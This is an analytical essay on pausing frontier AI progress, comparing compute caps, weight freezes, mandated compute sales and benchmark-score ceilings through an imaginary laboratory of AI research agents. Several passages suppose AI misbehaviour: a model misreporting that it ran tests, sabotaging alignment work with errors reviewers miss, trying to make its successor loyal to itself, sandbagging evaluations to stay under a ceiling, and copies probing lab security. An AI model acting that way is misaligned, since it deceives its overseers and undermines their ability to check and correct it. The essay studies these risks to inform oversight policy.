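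Under MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, developers could train a 500-billion-parameter model on about 33 billion tokens. InstructGPT's training used roughly 950 million, according to token counts in Davidson and colleagues' survey, so developers could repeat that kind of training many times. R1's post-training used an estimated 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the limit. The limit therefore falls between the smaller-scale post-training of 2023 and the large-scale reinforcement learning of 2025.

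Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute to a technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The body could also make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving cars and other work it considered safe, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

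The draft agreement combines these limits with restrictions on research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, including improvements to post-training. The restrictions also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across unmonitored sites. Officials would forbid some of this research and monitor the rest, while work on specific applications such as drug discovery would stay legal. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum, and inspectors could make up to 20 surprise visits a year in each country. MIRI considers this feasible partly because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

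Chips are easier to monitor than researchers. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun a sample of the declared work. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so secret pretraining on a small cluster would be impractical. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 operations in 73 days, so an unmonitored cluster is a much bigger problem for that limit.

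Illegal post-training may also be harder to spot inside a declared facility. MIRI suggests connecting the chips with slow cables, because training in 2025 needed far more communication between chips than running a finished model did. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so slow cables would probably hinder it less than they hinder pretraining.

Companies could keep running existing models on monitored chips, so in principle the imaginary laboratory could keep all 30,000 agent-workdays of safety research a day. It could still lose some of that research, because owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. MIRI did not design the treaty around AI labor. It grants that automated alignment research might work if companies were much more careful than they are now, but calls relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

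The draft agreement also assumes that just running existing models cannot do much to bring superintelligence closer. MIRI made that judgment in August 2025 and warned that if it stopped being true, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive inspections. A year later, OpenAI's agents were doing three workdays of research for every one by its human staff. A country adopting the agreement today would need rules about what its models may work on.

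### The same methods serve safety and capability

In post-training, developers do much of the work of making a model safe. To teach it to refuse dangerous requests or admit uncertainty, they collect examples, have people rate its answers, and reward the better ones. They use the same methods to improve its programming.

InstructGPT shows how closely alignment and capability are connected. OpenAI trained it to do what users ask in the way they intend, which is close to a definition of alignment. A version with 1.3 billion parameters then outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on one test of truthfulness and two of summarizing. Many other tests showed little or no improvement, so alignment training does not always raise capability. An inspector who knew only how many operations OpenAI had used could not have predicted which tests would improve. Grading each step of a solution also serves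 both purposes. It rewards reasoning that people can follow, which is useful for safety, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that it improved math performance about as much as using eight times the compute would have.

Bug fixes make the line even harder to draw. A developer has good reason to fix a coding agent that gives up whenever a tool returns an error message, but the fixed agent will also finish longer tasks.

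A list of approved methods does not separate these cases, because one approved method can serve every purpose. The cases differ in which tasks the developer chooses and what it rewards. MIRI's inspectors would see both, since they have access to the code and data, but they would still have to predict what a model will learn from those tasks and rewards.

Under a tight cap, developers could not correct the model they rely on for research, and alignment researchers could not try new training methods on it. They could still study its internal workings, test its behavior and train smaller models. The 10^22 FLOP that MIRI would allow without permission is enough to train a model of 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. To find out whether a remedy that works on such a model also works on one sixty times larger, researchers would have to train the larger one.

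### The laboratory repairs a fault

Suppose a hold begins just after the imaginary laboratory finishes a model with 500 billion parameters and 10^26 FLOP of pretraining. The copies doing safety research turn out to have a fault: they sometimes report that they have run a test when they have not. The engineers prepare a million coding tasks and use reinforcement learning to reward honest reports. If the model makes one attempt at each task and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, that comes to 10^10 tokens. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so the repair costs

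8 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.04% of the pretraining compute. It takes less than four hours on the 15,000 chips the laboratory reserves for safety experiments, with the chips running at half their pretraining speed.

With a cap of zero, the laboratory has to keep a model that misreports its own work, and must spend part of its 30,000 daily workdays rechecking that work. A budget of 10^23 FLOP for the whole hold is enough for two repairs of such a fault and half of a third, so a fault that appears after those two repairs stays in the model. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP, read literally, applies to each run separately, so the laboratory may make this repair once the inspectors approve it and apply to make another the following week.

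Suppose the laboratory makes one repair every week, each for a good reason, and each improves the model as much as 3% more pretraining compute would. The 3% is an assumption, but a repair could plausibly improve capability. For example, a model that must report its tests truthfully has some incentive to run them. If the gains multiply, the compute-equivalent gain is 4.7 after one year and about 100 after three, as if the laboratory had pretrained the model with 10^28 FLOP. The three-year figure is probably too high, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers apply many techniques to the same kind of task. If the effect of each repair falls to 1.5% in the second year and 0.75% in the third, the total gain is about 15.

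A year of these repairs uses 2% of the original compute. At that rate, the laboratory would need more than 16 years to reach the EU's threshold for modified models, which is a third of the original compute.

This can happen without anyone at the laboratory cheating. An engineer who did want a stronger model could use the same million tasks, chips and four hours, but reward code for passing its tests instead of rewarding honest reports. Inspectors could test the model before and after each run and reject any run that raised its scores, but then the test would be the real limit and the compute cap would matter little. Inspectors could avoid judging the purpose of each run only if the cap were zero, because the weights would then never change.

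## Freezing the weights, 2024 to 2026

The strictest cap on post-training would be a hold in the most literal sense. Developers could run the frontier models they already have, but could not change them or replace them with stronger ones. An inspector could check this fairly easily, because anyone with access to the weight files can compute a short digital fingerprint that changes if a single weight changes. The inspector would still have to make sure that the developer was not training another model elsewhere, but would not have to choose a test or judge the purpose of a training run.

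The developer could still change everything around the weights. It could run more copies at higher speed, let each copy think for longer, give the copies new tools and instructions, and save notes for later copies to read.

### The open half of the stack

Proposals for moratoriums on new data centers gained support in 2026. In June a sympathetic critic argued that even a well-run moratorium would hold back only half of what makes AI systems capable. The critic divided capability into six layers: pretraining, post-training, inference compute, scaffolds, context, and a digital environment that people increasingly build for AI agents. A shortage of data centers slows progress in the first three layers but hardly affects the others. A scaffold can be a few hundred lines of code, and instructions for a workflow are a text document. Developers need some inference compute to test them, but far less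 than they need to train a frontier model, and the testing can't be detected by satellite.

A freeze on weights stops the training of frontier models, whereas a moratorium would only slow it. The freeze still allows inference compute to grow.

The critic cites early evidence that instructions written by people for a particular workflow raise agents' pass rates by about 16 percentage points, but has several doubts about the argument. The easiest gains in prompting may already have been made. Scarce inference compute would slow the trial and error that finds better scaffolds. Teams of agents, which the critic has tried to build with limited success, may not work well until the underlying models improve. Together, these layers might therefore make a fixed model only two or three times as capable, rather than ten. Capability has no agreed unit, so those factors are a rough guess. But if teamwork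 among agents depends on better models, a freeze on weights would also hold back part of the upper half of the stack.

### Many attempts at one task

The simplest way to get more out of a frozen model is to let it try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that they all fail. With a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of success, 35 give about 51%, and 100 give 87%.

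Suppose the imaginary laboratory's model succeeds at 2% of month-long tasks, and a program can check whether a result is correct. With 35 attempts per task, the laboratory completes about half of those tasks. By METR's measure, the laboratory has a time horizon of a month, although the horizon of any single copy is far shorter.

Repeated attempts take a lot of labor. If one attempt takes 20 agent-workdays, 100 attempts take 2,000, so the laboratory's 30,000 agent-workdays of safety research each day cover 15 tasks, of which it completes 13. With a 2% success rate per attempt, it would complete 30 by trying 1,500 different tasks once each. Repetition lets the laboratory choose which hard problems to solve, but it solves fewer in total.

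*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested giving models repeated attempts at a problem without changing their weights. One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with existing tests that can check a repair. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repaired 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt. With 250 attempts per bug, it repaired 56% at least once. The best system of the time, which used stronger models, repaired 43% in one attempt.

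To estimate success for different numbers of attempts, the team generated N attempts at each problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the N all turn out to be wrong.

The measured gains fall far short of what the simple formula predicts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% in 10,000. If every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The formula fails because problems differ in difficulty. If ten of 100 tasks have a 20% chance per attempt and the other 90 have no chance, the average is 2%, but a hundred attempts at each task will solve ten tasks, not the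 87 the formula predicts. Copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge and bad habits, so when one copy fails, the next is also more likely to fail.

Even so, a frozen model can match a stronger one if it is run repeatedly. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the bugs with five attempts, for $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, solved 26.7% with a single attempt, for $51. A hold that forbids the stronger model may therefore not stop people from getting similar results.

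Some dangerous tasks are also easy to check. An attack on a web browser, for example, works if it reads the victim's files. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in an offline test, GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It did not build a working attack on Chrome. They think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed, and a freeze would rule out only the stronger model.

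### When nobody can check the answer

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the one that worked. Brown and colleagues also gave math problems to Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, and tested two common methods of choosing among its answers, a majority vote and a second model that rates answers. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one answer was correct for 82.9% of problems, and with 10,000 attempts, for 98.4%. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from choosing correctly on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%. A vote among enough attempts settles on the model's most common answer, so further attempts cannot help with any problem where that answer is wrong.

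An unreliable checker has a similar effect. Suppose reviewers accept every correct piece of work but also accept a fraction f of the faulty ones. Then

share of accepted work that is correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 2% of attempts are correct, and reviewers accept all of those and 5% of the faulty ones, only 29% of the accepted work is correct. Making more attempts produces more accepted work but doesn't change that share. To raise it to 95%, reviewers would have to accept only about 0.1% of faulty attempts.

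Much alignment research is in this position. A proof that a training method makes models honest when nobody is watching could contain a subtle mistake, or rest on an assumption that fails in the next generation of models. Carlsmith worries that people cannot tell good alignment work from bad, which in these terms would mean that f is high. It would be higher still if a model sabotaged the work on purpose, because the model could choose errors that its reviewers tend to miss.

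Other alignment work can be checked. Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether the copies find it, or ask the copies for inputs that make another model break a stated rule. But capabilities research is usually easier to check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers prediction error. Extra attempts will therefore tend to help capabilities research more. Nobody may use capabilities discoveries to train a stronger frontier model during the freeze, but a company could save them and use them all when it ends. Improvements to scaffolds are just as easy to test, and a company could use them immediately.

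### The same model in a different scaffold

*MedicalHarness* (2026) breaks a scaffold, also called a harness, into three procedures, which select what the model sees, carry out its actions, and end the run. A fair comparison of scaffolds changes these procedures and keeps the model, tasks, context limit and deadline the same.

Several comparisons from 2026 found large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gathers published cases. *Mingbird* (2026) summarizes a study in which Jason Starace tried three scaffolds with five models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds on simulated customer service for a shop.

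| Change of scaffold | Model and test | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the public SWE-agent to xAI's own | Grok 4, repairing software | up 14 to 16 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| From 15 tools to 2 | A fixed model, agent tasks from the company Vercel | from 80% to 100% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Among three scaffolds | Five models, questions for general assistants | up to 28 points within one model | *Mingbird* |
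| Among four scaffolds | GPT-4o, customer service | up to 27 points | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |

Some of this is noise. The customer-service test had 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and rerunning the same setup could change the result by about two tasks.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured the noise directly by repeating many of their runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, using three popular coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent. A rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching to another scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code,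 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

One of Liu and Han's checks comes close to simulating a year of scaffold development under a frozen model. They ran the slightly older Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its result on the 45 tasks was within one task of its results in the current release. They also cite a study in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought a fixed model no significant gain and nearly doubled the tokens it used.

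Some pairings of scaffold and model did show real effects. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, probably because it does not let a model continue an answer that has reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Many of the larger gaps in other studies come from single runs, and some from poor connections between scaffold and test. In one such study, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

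Context limits are another obstacle that a scaffold can remove. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested four open models with fixed weights. Liu and Han report that the paper's context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could see only 20,000 tokens at a time. Scaffolds seem to help most where something stops a model from using abilities it already has. Engineers can gain from fixing such a problem only once, which supports the June critic's lower guess.

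The coding results may still understate what a better scaffold could do during a long hold. Opus 5.5 already solves over 93% of the easier tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which leaves little room for improvement, although weaker models showed much the same pattern on the hard ones. All three scaffolds also run essentially one agent on one repair. A scaffold that organizes months of research can fail in more ways, so there is more room to improve it. Opus 5's ten-point gain from Intology's Locus system came on a research task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does much better on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models than in the standard one.

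Access to information can affect results more than the scaffold does. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published repair. The researchers discarded those runs to keep the test fair. During a hold, however, people and AI systems would keep publishing research, and a frozen model could look up methods discovered after its training ended.

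Scaffolds also affect how much work a laboratory gets for its money. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number of tasks solved. A laboratory in that position could triple its research labor on the same budget by switching from Claude Code to OpenCode.

### More inference every year

Unless a hold also limits chips, a frozen model will have more computation to run on each year. Epoch AI's Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a common measure of computing power, grew 2.6-fold. The estimate combines chip sales with Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index. As Bogaart and colleagues explain, newer chips can improve at running models by much more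 than their arithmetic speed suggests. This is partly because running an agent depends heavily on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory.

A regulator who tracked only arithmetic would therefore have missed nearly half of the growth. If the imaginary laboratory could buy chips and kept its share of a total that grew 4.6-fold every year, the same weights would take it from 30,000 agent-workdays of safety research a day to 138,000 after one year and about 635,000 after two. One year of data is not enough to show that the rate will last. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023.

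More capacity also allows more attempts per task. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often follows

share solved ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. A curve of this form through their two SWE-bench Lite results, 15.9% for one attempt and 56% for 250, gives a rough idea of the creep. If a laboratory spent all its new capacity on extra attempts, 4.6-fold growth would raise the 56% to about 66% after one year and 74% after two. This is an extrapolation from two points and an old model, and it applies only to work that a program can check.

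Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of memory chips from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many copies of a model could run as agents on the new hardware. With today's most capable models running nonstop, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, about 1.9 billion agents could run at once. These figures count hours and don't adjust for the quality of the work, which varies. They also include all of the world's new hardware, though most of it would do other work.

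Paying customers compete with research for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A laboratory can still shift chips toward research quickly. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, measured at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI also introduced better models in that period, so use of a frozen model might not have grown as fast.

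### Selling all the compute

The simplest of the AI Futures Project's options for pacing AI in the United States would freeze frontier models without inspecting their weights. It would require companies to use 100% of their computing power to run models for outside customers, leaving idle any chips those customers did not use. The group thinks the US government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

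Companies would have no chips left for frontier training, but they could prepare for the end of the rule. They could generate large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A company could also try to get training data through its customers, for instance by having an outside firm use the model to attempt tasks, grade the results and sell them back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and that auditors inside the companies check that they comply. It warns that the rule might be harder to apply internationally at short notice, and that each country might have to shut down most of its chips for a while instead.

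The imaginary laboratory's own safety research would fall from 30,000 agent-workdays a day to zero, because all of its chips would have to serve customers or stand idle. Universities and nonprofits could still buy access to the model and use copies of it for alignment research, but they would have to outbid other customers and would probably not be able to examine the model's internal workings. They also could not use the laboratory's chips for experiments that involve training, because the rule permits only inference.

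The AI Futures Project says it would be desirable to add a minimum share of compute for safety research if possible. The difficulty is that auditors would have to tell safety research from capabilities research, and even honest safety research can make models more capable. (The group's next option, with minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, addresses this by making companies publish the safety work, but it also lets some frontier training continue.)

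A direct freeze on weights would make a safety share less risky. If an inspector has the fingerprint of the frontier model, a discovery made on the 25,000 safety chips cannot get into that model during the hold, whatever its purpose. Auditors would still have to watch for secret training on those chips and for discoveries that a company was saving for later. But they could let most borderline research go ahead, and the laboratory would keep its 30,000 agent-workdays.

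### No safety training either

Like a post-training cap of zero, frozen weights rule out repairs, so the laboratory would have to keep the model that misreports its tests. Engineers could work around some faults by rewriting the model's instructions, having another model check its reports, or having the scaffold run each test instead of relying on a copy's report. These measures use up some of the labor, and a model that is trying to deceive its users may get past them. The AI Futures Project says that a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself should take the model out of service until the company has good safeguards. Under a literal freeze, the company could replace it only with an older model, which would presumably be a weaker researcher.

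An exemption for safety training would solve this but bring back the problem that each weekly repair might also make the model more capable.

### One copy and the whole laboratory

Under a freeze on weights, a laboratory can still add a lot of research labor by running its best existing model on as many chips as it can get. The amount of work can grow severalfold a year without any new training. The laboratory mainly loses the ability to repair the model itself and to run training experiments at the largest scale.

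Capability creep depends on whether one measures a single copy or the whole laboratory. If an auditor gave one copy a single attempt at each task, with the same scaffold, documents and thinking time as on the first day of the hold, its score should never rise, apart from noise. No limit on training compute can guarantee that. In practice, the laboratory would give each copy a better scaffold and more to read. Evidence from coding suggests that new general-purpose scaffolds bring small gains, and that a scaffold occasionally brings a large gain by removing a specific obstacle.

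The laboratory as a whole can improve much more, because it can make many attempts at a task and keep one that works. This helps most with tasks such as writing software or breaking into it, and least with the alignment problems that are hardest to judge.

How much this matters depends on the danger the hold is meant to prevent. A freeze on weights addresses much of the risk that a single copy could outwit its supervisors. It does less against many copies searching for a flaw in the laboratory's security, because they need to succeed only once. To limit that danger, a regulator would have to restrict the number of copies or the inference compute spent on each task, but either restriction would also reduce the safety research.

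## Ceilings on benchmark scores, 2025 and 2026

Under a benchmark ceiling, no model may score above a set mark on a chosen benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Developers may still change a model's weights and everything around them, as long as its score doesn't exceed the mark.

A ceiling on benchmark scores covers every improvement that the test can detect. A model that scores above the ceiling is illegal, whether the gain came from a better algorithm, cleaner data or a year of weekly reinforcement learning. Inspectors do not have to judge the purpose of any training run. A laboratory can still repair a model that misreports test results, provided the repaired model stays under the ceiling.

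The drawback of a ceiling on scores is that a model has to exist before anyone can test whether it exceeds the ceiling. Developers could test unfinished versions during training and stop as they approached the limit. But if capability jumped past the limit between two tests, they would have to delete the model or lock it away.

### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark covers few skills and soon stops being useful. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that models tend to saturate a benchmark, or get close to a perfect score on it, within one to three years. To address this, Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

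Few models take every test, so Epoch AI compares the tests through models that took more than one. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems in math and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder math test. Many such pairs show how difficult each benchmark is relative to the others, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the hard ones. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark. In its basic form the curve is

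expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the curve is steep, a small rise in capability takes models from failing most of the benchmark to passing most of it.

An index value is hard to interpret without the corresponding benchmark scores. In that listing, GPT-5 mini has a value of about 142, and a version of the smaller GPT-5 nano has about 139. On FrontierMath, that three-point gap corresponds to scores of 19% for GPT-5 mini and 8% for the GPT-5 nano version.

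In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-founded estimates of how uncertain each value is. Legislators could use those estimates, for instance by forbidding any AI model with more than a 5% chance of exceeding the ceiling. They would also have to name a version of the index, because a new method can change the values of AI models that have not themselves changed.

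The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the ECI, perhaps concentrated on risky skills such as automating AI research. The index would include some private benchmarks, which are harder for companies to game, and auditors would also see results for unreleased models. The group mostly wants to use the index to tell when capability is rising too quickly, in which case the government would increase the share of computing power that companies must spend on customers and safety research. The group mentions an ECI limit only as a more complicated variant of another proposal, and the limit would apply only to models that do AI research.

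### One model, two scores

A ceiling also has to specify how testers run the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much this matters. Its 135 small turn-based games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the median person who finished the level. People can solve every game, but according to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, no model from the biggest companies had reached 1% in the spring of 2026.

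In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's score tripled when the company kept the reasoning between actions and summarized old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation replied that it standardizes the setup to compare companies fairly.

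Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it can also use the memory features its developer built. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Highest listed score |
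|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Which company would have to stop depends on the setup. A ceiling of 75% on the standard score would forbid Fable 5.2 and allow the other three, while a ceiling of 99% on the highest score would forbid both OpenAI models and allow Fable 5.2.

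The standard score is better for comparing models, but it makes a poor limit. Customers and researchers can use the adapted setup, so its score is closer to the capability they have. If the law limited only the standard score, a developer could keep improving its memory features without ever approaching the limit. A limit on the adapted score would require repeated testing, since a company could finish a better setup the week after a test.

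The law would also have to specify the model's reasoning effort. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort, 17.5% at low effort and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning turned off. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level.

Comparing scores from different setups can badly distort the apparent pace of progress. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many outlets compared its 99.9% on the adapted setup with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

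Regulators could ban adapted setups during a hold, but that would waste research labor. ARC Prize found that the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast across runs where both setups solved the same game at the same effort level.

### When a test is full

By late November, eight months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize listed six releases scoring above 96% on it. A ceiling on scores near the top of such a test would not stop models from improving. GPT-6 Astra already needed 52% fewer actions per level than the median person, and a successor that needed half as many actions as Astra would score barely higher.

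Scores near a benchmark's ceiling can hide large differences between models. Ten releases have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in the series, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6, which came out on the same day. Those two have listed scores of 35% and 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, though some of that gap may come from the setup. The limit is starker in math, where a near-perfect score left a great deal of harder mathematics untested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in September, and two months later Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

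Saturation is less of a problem for a hold that starts early enough. If the hold caps scores at 50% and developers comply, no permitted model will saturate the test. In late 2026, it is hard to find tests on which the strongest models still score around the middle of the range. Combining benchmarks helps only while some of them are not yet saturated.

### Errors near the limit

Even a test with room at the top is imprecise. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by the slope of the logistic curve turns this into an error in capability:

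error in C ≈ 1 / (a × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

On a 100-question test with a steepness of 0.3, roughly the steepness that the two FrontierMath scores above imply, the error is 0.7 index points for a model that scores 50%, 1.1 points at 90% and 3.4 points at 99%. The 3.4-point error is larger than the gap between the versions of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini.

School testing has the same problem. Smarter Balanced's *Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement* explains that a student's margin of error depends on the student's level. Smarter Balanced also calculates how accurately its tests sort students into performance categories. Designers can choose where a test is precise. *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that 1,000 questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range well, while mixing difficulties covers a wide range with more noise. A hold needs the narrow kind, with questions that a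 model at the ceiling gets right about half the time.

Some models will still be misclassified. Suppose the ceiling is 80% on a test of 100 questions. A legal model whose true average is 75% will score above 80% about one time in ten, and a forbidden model whose true average is 85% will score 80% or lower about as often. If a developer submits five slightly different versions of the forbidden model, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes.

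Regulators could limit retests, or halve the standard error by using four times as many questions. They could also lower the working limit to 72%, two standard errors below the real limit. A model that averages 80% would then pass only about 3% of the time. However, the lower limit would also require the AI systems doing safety research during the hold to be weaker.

Published scores can change by more than chance would explain. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) tracked the math scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. The announcement listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% in the early afternoon, 78% three hours later and 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. With a ceiling between 78% and 87.8%, Fable 5.1's legality would have depended on which published score was used, so regulators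 would need to run the tests themselves.

### Skills outside the test

The larger problem is that the test leaves out skills that everyday work requires. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of its index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

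This gap leaves room for capabilities to creep upward during a hold. A developer could train its model in the judgment it lacks, making it far more useful or far more dangerous, while the model's index value hardly changed.

A single number also lets a developer trade one skill against another. A model could get worse at recalling obscure facts and better at planning experiments while its overall score stayed the same. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four scales instead. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single index can reproduce both patterns.

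Four ceilings would make such trades harder but produce more false alarms. If a legal model has a 10% chance of breaching each ceiling by luck, and the errors are independent, it has a 34% chance of breaching at least one.

A ceiling can also ban harmless systems. Faisal reports that an entry that anyone can run offline solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the foundation's 2026 contest. Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A 90% ceiling would ban the puzzle solver but allow Fable 5. Regulators could exempt narrow systems, but they would then have to decide what counts as narrow.

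A ceiling would also change developers' incentives. Epoch AI fitted its index to models whose developers wanted high scores. Under a ceiling, developers would want as much useful capability as possible for a given score, so the relationship between scores and capability might change. Developers could raise capability without raising the score honestly, by improving skills the tests don't measure, or dishonestly, by training a model to do worse when tested.

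### Private tests and new ones

Advocates of a ceiling can reply that tests need not be public or permanent. ARC-AGI-2 has one set of 120 "semi-private" tasks and another of 120 fully private ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the semi-private tasks carry some risk of leaking because testers have sent them to companies' commercial systems. Regulators could avoid this risk by testing models on machines that their developers cannot observe.

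A ceiling would slightly change the reason for keeping test tasks secret. Testers normally worry that leaked answers will raise scores. A developer trying to stay under a ceiling would instead use leaked tasks to make its model fail them while keeping the underlying skill. That would be harder with tasks the developer had never seen.

Replacing tests regularly would address saturation and cover some of the missing skills. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. Each new test would need its own ceiling. Regulators could set it by keeping a reference model that scored exactly at the old ceiling and using that model's score on the new test as the limit.

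The limit would then depend on the reference model's particular strengths and weaknesses. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 90.4%. On ARC-AGI-3, their listed scores were 7.8% and 30.2%. If GPT-5.6 had been the reference, Opus 5 would have been within the limit on ARC-AGI-2 but far over it on ARC-AGI-3. Using several reference models or more tests would make the limit steadier.

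### The laboratory trains for longer tasks

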